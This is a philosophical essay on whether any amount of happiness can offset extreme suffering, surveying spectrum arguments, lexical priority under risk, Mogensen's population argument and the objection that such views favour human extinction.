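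A step could also break the chain by making things neither better nor worse. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, grant that this blocks the argument formally, but think it raises problems of its own. If having a hundred people in slightly cooler water is not clearly worse than having one in the hotter water, we can try a million, or 10^100. As long as some number makes each step worse, the argument still works with larger numbers. To stop it, there must be a pain such that *no* number of slightly milder pains is clearly worse.

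Thornley finds a similar consequence in theories on which adding certain lives makes a population neither better nor worse. Some of these theories imply that no number of lives containing only one second of suffering can be worse than a single life containing only two seconds of it. That is hard to accept, since the lives differ only in how long the suffering lasts.

Still, incomparability softens Thornley's own objection to the threshold view. Suppose there is a band between the suffering that happiness can offset and the suffering that it cannot, and that a package with suffering in this band is neither better nor worse than nothing once it contains enough happiness. If the suffering in his second package lies in the band, the first package is better than nothing, but it does not follow that it is better than the second. We may then choose the second, with long lives for all those people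 and a slightly hotter fire. A tiny change in suffering can still cross either edge of the band, though the change in value at each edge is less drastic than at a single threshold.

Vagueness might explain why we cannot find the exact point where suffering becomes too extreme to offset. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some spectrum arguments arise from vagueness, although they differ in form from the paradox of the heap. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that badness can be vague, and finds it especially odd to say that it is vague whether something is infinitely bad. But defenders of the threshold view can say that it is vague which pains count as extreme, but that clear cases such as torture lie beyond the line.

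Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, examines what happens if statements can be partly true. Suppose that "this step makes things worse" is 0.9999 true for each of the 9,500 steps. On a weak form of transitivity, the small shortfalls add up, so the steps guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 1 − 9,500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 true. On a strong form, the conclusion is at least as true as the least true step, so it is at least 0.9999 true. Knutsson finds that the validity of the spectrum argument depends on the form of transitivity, so someone who accepts the weak form can hold that every step is nearly true and the conclusion nearly false. However, degrees of truth don't help someone choose between two packages when "the second is better" is half true.

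Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer a related diagnosis of Parfit's series of populations leading to the Repugnant Conclusion. They think some of its steps are only "almost better", a relation that is not transitive. In voting, similarly, a majority may prefer B to A, a majority C to B, and a majority A to C. If each step is better on most reasonable ways of weighing pain against numbers, but the exceptions differ from step to step, there may be no weighting on which every step is better.

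People who think happiness can offset any suffering must also draw a sharp line, as Thornley shows with a long, turbulent life that is barely good on balance. One extra hangnail makes it barely bad, so on total utilitarianism a single life without the hangnail is better than any number of lives with it. But this line is easier to accept. The two lives might score 0.01 and −0.01, so a tiny change in pain makes a tiny change in value, and the great difference between the populations comes only from adding bad lives. At the line between suffering that happiness can offset and suffering that it cannot, by contrast, one extra degree of heat already matters more than everything on the other side.

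### A price that rises without limit

Bergman's own answer is that the compensation ratio climbs steeply before it reaches the threshold. He measures suffering by some physical quantity that rises with it, such as the number of pain-signalling neurons that fire, and asks how much of a similar quantity for happiness his ideal being would require. He thinks that this price grows without limit as suffering approaches the threshold, so that the move to "no amount is enough" is the natural end of a process. His graphs put the threshold at 5. If the price of suffering at level *x* is 1/(5 − *x*) units of happiness, it rises like this:

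| Level of suffering | Happiness needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 10 |
| 4.99 | 100 |
| 4.999 | 1,000 |
| 4.999999 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | no amount is enough |

Bergman's curve, which climbs towards infinity as suffering nears the threshold, is better than a view on which a month of happiness offsets suffering at 4.999 and no amount offsets suffering at 5. As Bergman says himself, it puts the radical part of his view below the threshold, because some suffering there could be offset only by a finite amount of happiness that the universe could never produce. Bentham's Bulldog had written that the badness of pain would have to jump suddenly to infinity. He conceded that this was imprecise, since the curve has no sudden jump. But he stood by his main point, that the happiness needed is finite at one level of suffering and infinite at a level only 0.001 higher.

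For the same reason, the curve does not answer the spectrum argument. Suppose we replace one person at level 5 with any number of people at 4.99. Offsetting each of them takes 100 units of happiness, so a finite amount can offset even a trillion of them, but no finite amount can offset the one person at level 5. The same is true at 4.999999, so however small the step, one person at the threshold is still worse than any number of people just below it.

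A commenter defended Bergman by pointing out that on such a view there is no worst suffering that happiness can offset, just as there is no largest number below 5. Thornley's first package therefore does not exist as he described it, but he does not need the worst case. With suffering at 4.999, a population worth 1,001 units makes the first package better than nothing, while at level 5 even a population worth a trillion times as much does not. Thornley replied that 1,000,001 is only slightly larger than 1,000,000, even though there are infinitely many numbers between them.

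Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, found a gap in the argument for the curve. Bergman had written that a threshold is inevitable once the amount of happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit. But that amount could be the square of the level of suffering, which grows without limit and is finite at every level. Bergman admitted the error. People who think that this amount has no upper limit can therefore consistently deny that there is a threshold.

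Kwa also showed that it is hard to accept a very large but finite number of happy lives as what it takes to offset extreme suffering. If it takes 10^50 happy lives to offset a cluster headache, there is room for fifty levels of suffering, each ten times as bad as the last. If it takes 1 followed by ten billion zeros, there is room for ten billion levels. It would then be right to give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 to spare one person a headache at level 10,000,000,010, even though the two headaches would presumably feel almost the same. So a person who avoids the threshold by choosing an enormous finite number faces a milder form of the problem in Bruce's example.

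### Steps that are larger than they look

If the line marks a real break in experience, the pains on either side of it are not nearly alike, and the critics are wrong to call the step small. In an unsigned reply to *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, evidently his, Bergman argues that suffering just below the line feels extremely different from suffering above it. He compares this to starting from 1 and subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27, and so on. The result keeps getting lower but never reaches 0.2, because the total subtracted never exceeds 1/2. Likewise, extreme suffering might keep getting less bad without ever ceasing to be extreme. This is true of steps that shrink, but the steps in the water example are all the same size and do reach a hot bath.

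Avi Parrack, a colleague of Bentham's Bulldog, offered a better analogy. If you repeatedly warm a thimble of water by an imperceptible amount and add more molecules each time, every step seems to leave you with more water, until it boils away and the thimble is empty. Bentham's Bulldog answers that boiling is a causal process that starts at some temperature, whereas nothing similar triggers moral badness. This doesn't settle the matter, because suffering itself results from a causal process in the brain. The analogy also suggests where to look for a large step. Heating water by the last degree before boiling takes little energy, but turning it into steam then takes over 500 times as much. Similarly, a tiny rise in the temperature of a bath might cause an enormous change in how it feels.

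Bruce agrees that suffering can rise suddenly with temperature. People can tolerate water at 35 degrees Celsius for a very long time, but above 40 it soon becomes hard to bear, because the nerve endings that detect painful heat start to fire. However, the sudden change is in the nerve signal, and suffering may rise smoothly with that signal. He thinks Bergman needs positive evidence that the feeling itself jumps, and so far Bergman has offered only the reaction to the torture deal.

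Elif, a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's article, tried to say where the leaps are. She proposed five levels of pain from holding a hand in hot water for a minute, ranging from one that a person can ignore to one, above 53 degrees, that destroys the ability to make decisions. The levels depend on how willing a person would be to accept the pain for a reward. Another commenter asked her about two people with a hand in water at 53 degrees, one for 59.9 seconds and one for 60.1. If the line falls between them, sparing one person the longer exposure matters more than sparing everyone on Earth the shorter one. Elif replied that pains nobody can tell apart belong to the same level. But a chain of pains, each indistinguishable from the next, connects any two levels, so if this rule holds without exception, there is only one level.

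The threshold view requires that pain at some point becomes so much worse that no number of people in milder pain can make up for the difference. Even if pain suddenly became a thousand times as bad at 53 degrees, a thousand and one people just below that temperature would still suffer more in total than one person just above it.

One reader, Raph, suggested that the line falls where a pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that this could depend on the colour of the light in the room. If changing a lamp made a barely bearable pain unbearable, then on Raph's view changing it would be worse than inflicting the bearable pain on unimaginably many more people. Raph could answer that the pain itself is different if the light has broken the sufferer's resistance, as Swenson's account of pain would allow. But it would still be hard to believe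 that this difference outweighs the pain of all those other people.

Bentham's Bulldog also has a version of the argument that crosses the threshold of intensity only at the last step. It starts with ten minutes of a pain above the threshold. Each step replaces every pain with 100,000 pains of the same intensity that last one second less, until each lasts a single second. That takes 599 steps and produces 10^2,995 victims. The last step then replaces every one-second pain with ten minutes of a pain just below the threshold. Someone who believes in a leap can accept all the earlier steps and reject only the last, but they must then hold that one second above the threshold is worse than ten minutes just below it for any number of people. They can instead say that a second is too short to count, but then they need another line, somewhere between one second and ten minutes, which raises the same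 questions.

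## How much should a small risk of extreme suffering count?

Arguments about where to draw the line compare certain outcomes, but most real choices only change how likely outcomes are. Driving to the shops slightly raises the chance that someone will burn in a car crash, and staying home slightly raises the chance of a kitchen fire. Anyone who thinks happiness cannot offset extreme suffering has to decide how much a small chance of such suffering counts, and every simple answer has an unwelcome consequence.

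Thornley, commenting on Bergman's essay, gives the example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. If avoiding extreme suffering has lexical priority over pleasure, we must first work out which flavour leads to less of it in expectation, that is, when we multiply the suffering in each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. We may consider which tastes better only if the two flavours come out exactly equal. Even if we start by treating the risks as equal because we have no idea which is greater, the slightest evidence breaks the tie. If the chocolate is on sale across the road and the vanilla on this side, chocolate carries a slightly greater risk of a terrible accident, and no amount of pleasure from its taste could justify crossing.

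A finite compensation ratio avoids this result. Suppose the accident would be a million times as bad as the better flavour is good, and crossing the road adds a one-in-100-million chance of it. The risk then counts for a hundredth as much as the pleasure, so we should cross.

### Every chance, only certainty, or a cut-off

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives the general argument against theories on which some reason outweighs every quantity of a lesser good. One example is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that no amount of good justifies knowingly punishing an innocent person. The view that no amount of happiness justifies causing extreme suffering has the same form. Suppose an act would bring great happiness but has some probability of causing extreme suffering. Huemer sees only three ways to decide whether the act is permissible, and he finds fault with all of them.

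We could say that every chance counts, however small. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, so on Anscombe's view no court could ever convict anyone. On a view that ranks outcomes, we should choose the act with the least expected extreme suffering. This would not forbid everything, because staying at home is risky too. But ordinary happiness would then matter only as a means, for instance because rested people are better at preventing agony. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the main harm in stubbing a toe would be the tiny chance that it leads to torturous pain.

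We could instead give extreme suffering priority only when it is certain to occur. Enough happiness could then justify a 99.99% chance of someone being tortured, and because we are almost never certain what our acts will do, this priority would hardly ever affect a decision.

A cut-off between these extremes seems more sensible, but it can permit each of two acts while forbidding us to do both. Suppose enough happiness can justify a risk of extreme suffering below 1%, and no amount can justify a greater one. Act A would make a thousand people very happy and has a 0.6% chance of causing someone extreme suffering. Act B would do the same for a different thousand people, at an independent risk of 0.6%. Each act is permissible, whether or not we perform the other. But if we perform both, the chance of extreme suffering is about 1.2% (1 − 0.994 × 0.994), which is above the cut-off, so doing both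 is wrong however happy the two thousand people would be. Huemer thinks this cannot be right. He argues that if each of two acts is permissible regardless of the other, the pair must be permissible too, a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

A defender of the cut-off could reply that B stops being permissible once we have done A, because our risks add up. Huemer answers by imagining a court that has a 1% cut-off for punishing the innocent and convicts people only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%. After about a thousand convictions, the chance that at least one of the convicts is innocent passes 1%, and the court would have to stop convicting people. It is also unclear whose risks to add up. If other people's risks count, something a stranger did yesterday could make my act wrong today. If only my own count, a juror who has already voted to convict one defendant would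 need stronger proof in the next trial than a new juror would.

Another reply is to apply the cut-off to each person who might suffer, so that the court may go on convicting as long as no defendant has more than a 1% chance of being innocent. Huemer shows that this rule can forbid one act while permitting a much worse one. With a cut-off of 10%, it forbids an act that has a 10.1% chance of causing one person's torture. But it permits an act that picks one of ten groups of a million people at random and causes the torture of everyone in it, because each person faces a risk of only 10%, even though a million people are certain to be tortured.

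Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If certain torture has some finite weight *W*, which could still be enormous, then a probability *p* of torture has weight *p* × *W*. Acts A and B weigh 0.006*W* each and 0.012*W* together, so the weight doesn't jump suddenly when we combine them.

### The same small chance in many galaxies

Bentham's Bulldog turns Huemer's problem into an argument that enough small pains are worse than torture. Suppose we can either spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe or take a one-in-*N* chance of preventing one person's torture, where *N* is too large for anyone to write out. He thinks it is clearly better to prevent the stubbed toes. He also assumes that which option is better doesn't depend on events in distant galaxies that neither option affects. Now imagine *N* galaxies, each with a planet like ours and the same choice. If preventing the stubbed toes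 is better in each galaxy, it is better in all of them together. But taking the chance in every galaxy would prevent one torture on average, so some enormous number of stubbed toes must be worse than one torture.

The same reasoning applies to happiness. If a good dinner for everyone on Earth is worth a one-in-*N* risk of someone's torture, then enough good dinners are worth one person's certain torture.

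Preventing one torture on average does not guarantee preventing any. With *N* independent chances of one in *N*, the probability of preventing at least one torture is only about 63%. With ten times as many galaxies it is over 99.99%, but it never reaches 100%. Someone who gives priority only to torture that is certain could therefore accept every step and still deny the conclusion, though we have seen that this view has almost no practical use. Someone with a cut-off has to deny that we can judge each galaxy separately, because the risk is negligible in each galaxy but far above any reasonable cut-off over all of them.

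People who say every chance counts are more consistent, because they prefer the tiny chance of preventing torture both in one galaxy and in all of them. Elif, the commenter who proposed five levels of pain, accepts this. She would rather prevent a 10^-100 chance of one second of pain at the highest level than prevent 10^100 years of pain at the level below, as long as those years are separate experiences that don't build up into something worse.

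Bergman also thinks we ought to pursue any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small. He reasons that utilitarians can multiply both sides of a comparison by the same number, so a blissful life with a one-in-10-billion chance of lifelong torture is worth creating if and only if 10 billion blissful lives are worth one life of torture. He denies that they are, so he also refuses the tiny risk, although he had noticed an urge to round it to zero when he debated Filan. He adds that on some theories in physics every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so even a tiny probability corresponds to someone's real suffering.

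Bergman and Bentham's Bulldog agree that the small risk and the large population must be judged alike, but disagree about which of the two judgements to trust. Ordinary behaviour supports Bentham's Bulldog. People drive to restaurants although a crash could leave them with terrible burns, and hardly anyone thinks this unreasonable. Sidgwick appealed to similar behaviour against Gurney. Bergman can reply that drivers rarely think about the victims, and that enough drives are sure to produce some.

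### Lists of values and negligible risks

Defenders of lexical priority have looked for a way to apply it without letting tiny risks decide everything. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical priority can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and attributes some of the trouble to how critics represent it. They often give the worse outcome a value of minus infinity. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why this fails with the example of a doctor choosing among three drugs. Each drug cures a fatal disease but can also cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so the three drugs are counted as equally good.

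The remedy is to give each outcome a list of finite numbers, like Bergman's pairs, and calculate the expected value of each number separately. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the doctor must choose the last drug. Smith's examples concern death, but the method is the same if the first number measures extreme suffering.

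Lists do not solve the problem of the ice cream. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, imagines an official who may raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, which would please passengers but might kill pedestrians. In one version, a higher limit would make pedestrians so alert that the chance of carelessness would be only 0.1%, though carelessness would then reduce safety by 1,000 units. Under the old limit, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, which would reduce safety by 2 units. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so the official must keep the old limit, however much passengers would enjoy the new one. This seems reasonable because the expected loss is about a tenth higher under the new limit, but the list would require the same choice if it were only a billionth higher.

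Lee-Stronach therefore adds a cut-off for negligible risks, which can vary with the stakes and the time available to decide. Smith builds the cut-off into the rule for choosing. We set aside every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then compare the lists. Suppose a friend has a headache, and a drive to the pharmacy has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. If the cut-off is one in 50 million, the drive scores (0, 0) and leaving the friend in pain scores (0, −1), so we may drive. Smith leaves open whether we may also stay at home. He asks what a theory of choice would need in order to represent lexical priority, and does not argue that anything has it.

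He also found a serious difficulty with negligible risks. Whether a risk is negligible depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In a version of his example, a pile contains 100 million pills that look the same. Ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. Whether we may take one at random for the friend depends on what we count as one outcome.

| How we divide the outcomes | Chance of each bad outcome | Verdict with a cut-off of one in 50 million |
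|---|---|---|
| Poison or cure | 1 in 10 million | We may not give the pill |
| Each poisoned pill separately, and cure | 1 in 100 million | We may give the pill |
| Every pill separately | 1 in 100 million | None, because we have set aside every outcome |

Grouping outcomes that are equally bad does not help. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people and so on, the outcomes would differ in badness. We would then have to separate them, and each would become negligible. The rule would permit us to give the pill, even though the only change is that more lives are at stake. Lee-Stronach suggests calling an outcome negligible when it is improbable *compared with the most likely outcome*. This guarantees that at least one outcome remains, but dividing the outcomes more finely can still change which ones count.

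Smith's solution is to decide whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, there must be an explanation, such as sudden brake failure. If someone takes a random pill from a pile that includes poisoned ones and gets a poisoned one, no special explanation is needed. The same is true of each particular poisoned pill, so we cannot make the danger negligible by dividing it into the smaller risks of taking each one.

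This measure also solves Huemer's problem with acts A and B. On Smith's account, the possibility that A or B goes wrong is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two failures. So if we may ignore each risk separately, we may also ignore the risk that at least one of the acts goes wrong, and the pair is permissible.

But the solution can exclude risks that should count. In a billion drives, each with a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone, we should expect about ten deaths. Each would be abnormal, so an official who sets a speed limit for all the drives could ignore every one of them. Random draws raise the opposite problem. The risk never becomes negligible, however many tickets there are, because the losing ticket needs no more explanation than any other. On Smith's measure, we may cross the road for chocolate ice cream, but if the one-in-*N* chance in each galaxy comes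 from a random draw, that chance still takes priority over all the stubbed toes on the planet.

### Ordinary expected values with a limit

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, start from the claim that we should always save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. They argue that orthodox expected utility theory, which needs neither lists nor infinite numbers, can tell us what this requires under risk. In Smith's description of how this works, the total disvalue of headaches approaches a limit as the number of headaches grows, as in the earlier model with four types of pain, and the death is at least as bad as that limit.

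Suppose torture scores −10, while the total score for headaches never quite reaches −2, however many there are. Certain torture is then worse than any number of headaches. A probability *p* of torture has an expected score of −10*p*, so a chance of 20% or more is also worse than any number of headaches, while enough headaches can outweigh a smaller chance. The cut-off follows from the two scores, and tiny risks count for very little. Knutsson's cap on the total value of happiness would treat risk the same way.

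Huemer's problem takes a different form here. Suppose two acts each have a 12% chance of causing someone's torture, and each would spare a million people a headache. If only one million people were going to have headaches, sparing them would be worth almost 2 and the risk would count as −1.2, so we should act. If two million people are going to have headaches, sparing the first million gains almost nothing, because the other million headaches already add up to almost −2. Sparing all two million gains about 2, but the two risks together count as −2.4, so we should do neither act. The method never permits each act while forbidding the pair, because under it we can't judge either act without knowing about the other headaches.

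Smith objects that this places different value on different people's wellbeing, an objection close to the earlier complaint about limits. Huemer's principle assumes that we can judge some acts independently of others, and a supporter of the limit can reject that assumption. Still, most of us would find it strange to ask how many headaches there are in the world before deciding whether to drive to the pharmacy.

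### Small steps in risk

One reply to the spectrum argument was that suffering might get suddenly worse at the line, so no series of slight changes leads from ordinary pain to extreme suffering. Thornley argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that such a jump would not help, because probabilities can always change in small steps.

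He illustrates the idea of a leap with a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul waiting for a life on Earth can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which will feel mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's. If they are right, we cannot get from one life to the other by adding days, but we can by using a lottery. A 1% chance of Haydn's life, with the oyster's life otherwise, is better than the oyster's life for certain and worse than Haydn's for certain. We can raise that chance as gradually as we like, so expected welfare changes in small steps even if welfare does not.

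Suppose someone's life contains pain, but none beyond the threshold. A defender of the threshold view may insist that no benefit to others could make up for moving this person to a life that contains extreme suffering. Thornley asks the defender to accept only that gains to some number of people could make up for raising the *probability* of such a life by a tiny amount, such as 10^-100. Each of those people could move from a life barely worth living to an excellent one. To show how small the added risk is, he imagines a coin that lands heads with probability 10^-100. If you had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of seeing even one head would be less than 10^-73.

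Suppose giving a million people excellent lives is enough to make up for adding 10^-100 to one person's risk of extreme suffering. After 10^100 such steps, each benefiting a different million people, that person is certain to suffer extremely and 10^106 people have excellent lives. If no step made things worse, then by transitivity the final outcome is at least as good as the first, and the gains have made up for the extreme suffering.

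In his comments on Bergman's essay, Thornley makes each step even smaller. Each step now adds only a tiny probability that someone will suffer just beyond the line instead of just below it, for instance because a fire is slightly hotter. So a defender who rejects a step has to reject a tiny increase in the chance of a slightly hotter fire, however much everyone else would gain.

The argument requires that each step be acceptable however high the risk already is, and its opponents can reject this. Bergman, who thinks every chance counts, would reject the first step. Someone with a 1% cut-off can accept the early steps, but must say that no number of excellent lives can outweigh the step that raises the risk from just below 1% to 1%, although it adds no more risk than the others. Someone who gives priority only to suffering that is certain to happen must say the same about the last step.

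If the total value of happiness has a limit, each new million excellent lives adds slightly less value than the last, until the gain is worth less than the added risk. The decline is gradual, so no single step stands out. This is the most natural way to resist the argument, but it means that whether a million excellent lives are worth a 10^-100 chance of one person's agony depends on how many other people already live well.

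## What follows for whole populations and their future?

Most arguments for the threshold view begin by comparing agony with happiness, so they do little to persuade someone who judges that comparison differently. Mogensen's 2024 argument in the *Journal of Philosophy* avoids comparing the two directly. One of its two main premises compares tortured lives with barely bad lives, and the other compares barely bad lives with good ones. Together they lead to lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, on which no number of good lives makes up for adding even one life that is terrible enough.

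A barely bad life is just short of being worth living, perhaps because its small troubles slightly exceed its small pleasures. The first premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Most of us would think, for example, that ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony are worse than any number of barely bad lives.

The philosophers Erik Carlson and Tim Mulgan use the name "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured lives. Total utilitarianism implies it. If a tortured life scores −1,000 and a barely bad life −1, ten billion tortured lives add up to −10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion barely bad lives would be worse. Mulgan finds this at least as repugnant as Parfit's original conclusion about barely good lives.

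The second premise is that enough barely bad lives can outweigh any good lives. If we added a billion wonderful lives to the world along with enough barely bad ones, the world would be worse than if we had added no one. Anyone who denies this must hold that some lives are so valuable that we should accept any number of lives not worth living for their sake.

### From ten billion tortured lives to one

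The proof also uses completeness, transitivity and separability. Its first half shows by contradiction that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives, then so is a single tortured life.

1. By completeness, there is some number of barely bad lives, say a thousand, such that one tortured life is at least as good as all of them.
2. By separability, we can add the same lives to both sides of this comparison. Adding a tortured life shows that two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and a thousand barely bad ones. Adding a thousand barely bad lives shows that this mixture is at least as good as two thousand barely bad lives.
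3. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two thousand barely bad lives.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion barely bad lives, which contradicts the first premise.

This is the method that Jensen used for hours of agony and headaches. The second half of the proof brings in the good lives.

5. Take any population and any number of good lives. By the second premise, there is some number *n* such that the population is better as it is than with the good lives and *n* barely bad lives added.
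6. By the first half of the proof, *n* barely bad lives are better than one tortured life. By separability, they are still better when the original population and the good lives are present on both sides.
7. By transitivity, the original population is better than the same population with the good lives and one tortured life added.

The argument still works if *n* has to grow with the number of good lives, because one tortured life is worse than *any* number of barely bad ones. Bergman's ranking by pairs, which puts episodes of extreme suffering before ordinary welfare, satisfies all five premises if a tortured life is one that contains such an episode. The premises are therefore consistent, but whether they are true is a separate question.

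### What each way out costs

The table shows what someone who wants to avoid the conclusion would have to accept, if they keep transitivity and separability.

| What they give up | What they must then accept |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is still beyond compensation |
| The first premise | Enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, or the two cannot be ranked |
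| The second premise | Some good lives can make up for any number of barely bad lives |

Without completeness, step 1 fails, because one tortured life and a thousand barely bad ones may be impossible to rank. But the second half of the proof still works if we replace one tortured life with ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 people still to come. If that is right, ten billion tortured lives would be only one in every billion billion future lives. Mogensen also shows in a footnote that, even without completeness, adding one tortured life, with any number of good ones, is never *at least as good* as adding nobody, though the two options may be impossible to rank.

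Giving up the first premise is the natural choice for anyone who thinks that happiness can offset any suffering, and Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, argues for giving it up. The argument uses a series of lives that contain nothing but pain. The first is long and agonising, and the last consists of one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or slightly less painful. If the first premise is true, the series must contain two neighbouring lives such that no number of lives like the slightly better one, not even ten billion, is worse than a single life like the slightly worse one. This is the spectrum argument again, applied to whole lives, and it does not assume completeness.

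Scope neglect is another reason to doubt the first premise, that no number of barely bad lives could be as bad as mass torture. People who cannot feel the difference between a million and a trillion will tend to believe this whether or not it is true. Scope neglect does not explain the appeal of the second premise, which requires us to give more weight to large numbers of barely bad lives.

One could also reject both the first premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion by holding that a large enough number of barely bad lives cannot be ranked against the tortured ones. Mogensen finds that this requires giving up completeness anyway. The second premise, if true, also implies that the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however blissful the rest of that future.

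Some versions of total utilitarianism make it easier to reject the second premise. Nebel's, for example, separates important from trivial welfare. A barely bad life is bad only in trivial ways, so one life with a great deal of autonomy or meaning can outweigh any number of barely bad lives. The drawback is a kind of elitism, in which a few people's excellent lives would make it worthwhile to create billions of people who would have been better off never existing.

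Combining the two ways out leads to a worse conclusion. Suppose that a million excellent lives can make up for any number of barely bad lives, and that for any number of tortured lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. Then the same million excellent lives can make up for any number of tortured lives. Baker reaches a conclusion of this kind, which he calls the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion, and treats it as absurd. People who think that happiness can offset torture usually expect more torture to require more happiness, so they should reject the first premise and keep the second.

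### Would it be better if nobody else were born?

Mogensen thinks the biggest drawback of his conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. If even one future person will have a life bad enough to cross the threshold, it would be better if no more people came into existence.

This objection is older than the name "negative utilitarianism". Hedenius raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. The best-known version is in R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Popper. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would be certain to reduce suffering, and a ruler who aimed only to minimize suffering would have a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent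 world-exploder" and thought we should regard the act as wicked.

Smart expected Popper to answer that the ruler breaks two other principles, which require tolerance and forbid tyranny. But he thought these principles matter because intolerance and tyranny cause misery in the long run, and after the explosion no one would be left to suffer. Utilitarians who value happiness can object that the explosion destroys a great deal of it.

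Someone who holds the threshold view can make the same objection as long as the only suffering ahead is ordinary. If happiness can offset toothaches, a toothache does not justify ending the world. The problem arises when the future contains extreme suffering, as in the case Crisp presented in a 2021 essay for the *New Statesman*. He asks whether someone ought to deflect a huge asteroid that would otherwise permanently end all life on Earth. To judge the outcome, he borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis and imagines living through every painful and pleasant experience that would follow if the asteroid missed. He would not be eager to live through them all.

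Crisp then considers a single hour of torture by electric shock, which involves terror, humiliation and despair as well as pain. He thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that nothing could make up for that hour. If nothing could, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. He claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention. His academic paper *Pessimism about the Future* argues that this pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement.

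The paper raises a good objection to treating one hour as decisive. If the hour were spread across an immensely long and happy life as 3,600 widely separated seconds, it would seem a mistake to choose death over that life because of an occasional terrible twinge. Crisp answers that the objector may be thinking about how bad a single second is without grasping how bad all 3,600 are together. He adds that torture also involves dread, and that we can grasp how bad dread is only by imagining a run of moments. The second answer is more convincing, because separate seconds would leave little time for dread to build up. But it makes the threshold depend on how an episode unfolds, and it leaves open how long an episode must last before it can count against the whole future.

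### Replies to the extinction objection

Mogensen notes that we could set the threshold at a level of welfare so low that we could reasonably doubt anyone will ever live a life that bad. Extinction might then not be desirable. But the view would lose most of its appeal, because happiness might then be able to offset the suffering of the torture victims and cluster headache patients in the usual examples. And if 10^28 people are still to come, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in 10^28 for us to expect none. Bergman, who thinks every chance of extreme suffering counts, could not use this reply.

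A better reply is that a ranking of outcomes does not determine what anyone may do. Smart's ruler kills everybody, and we can think this is murder without thinking the empty world is worse. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's comments on Mogensen, Vinding adds that the view compares terrible lives only with good lives. Someone who holds it may also think that killing people, violating their rights or frustrating their wish to live is as bad as extreme suffering. If everyone freely chose not to have children, none of these things would happen, and fewer people would die in total, because everyone who is born dies. Vinding thinks most people would find this kind of extinction far less bad.

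We may also have reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on how much welfare the future contains. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen discusses Johann Frick's proposal that humanity is valuable in itself because of its intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. If we value something in this way, we want it to continue, just as we may want to keep an old building even if a better one could replace it. This explains why many people want humanity to survive but do not care about making the population as large as possible.

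Crisp's asteroid is harder to answer than Smart's weapon because the person who lets it hit does not kill anyone. Crisp argues that even people who believe in special duties to their families may think they must make great sacrifices to prevent terrible harm to strangers. Still, the asteroid would kill eight billion people, most of whom want to live, and someone who could save them without sacrificing anything surely has a strong duty to do so. The threshold view includes no rule for weighing this duty against the agony of people who do not exist yet.

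Other replies concern the effects of extinction. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, with no one left who might one day help them. Sentient life could also evolve again. Vinding considers the possibility that a temporary extinction would be followed by hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering that people could have prevented. Knutsson adds that spacefaring humans might reduce suffering elsewhere or multiply it enormously. He does not think it obvious, on balance, whether a negative utilitarian would ever find it best to kill everyone.

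Bergman thinks nobody has, or will soon have, the power to end all sentience and prevent its return. He also warns about irreversible acts a small group could carry out alone. If ten careful people judge such an act separately and nine see it would be a disaster, the tenth may still go ahead, so he would require broad agreement first. These are good reasons for people who hold the threshold view not to harm anyone, but they do not help with Crisp's asteroid case, because Crisp stipulates that life could never return.

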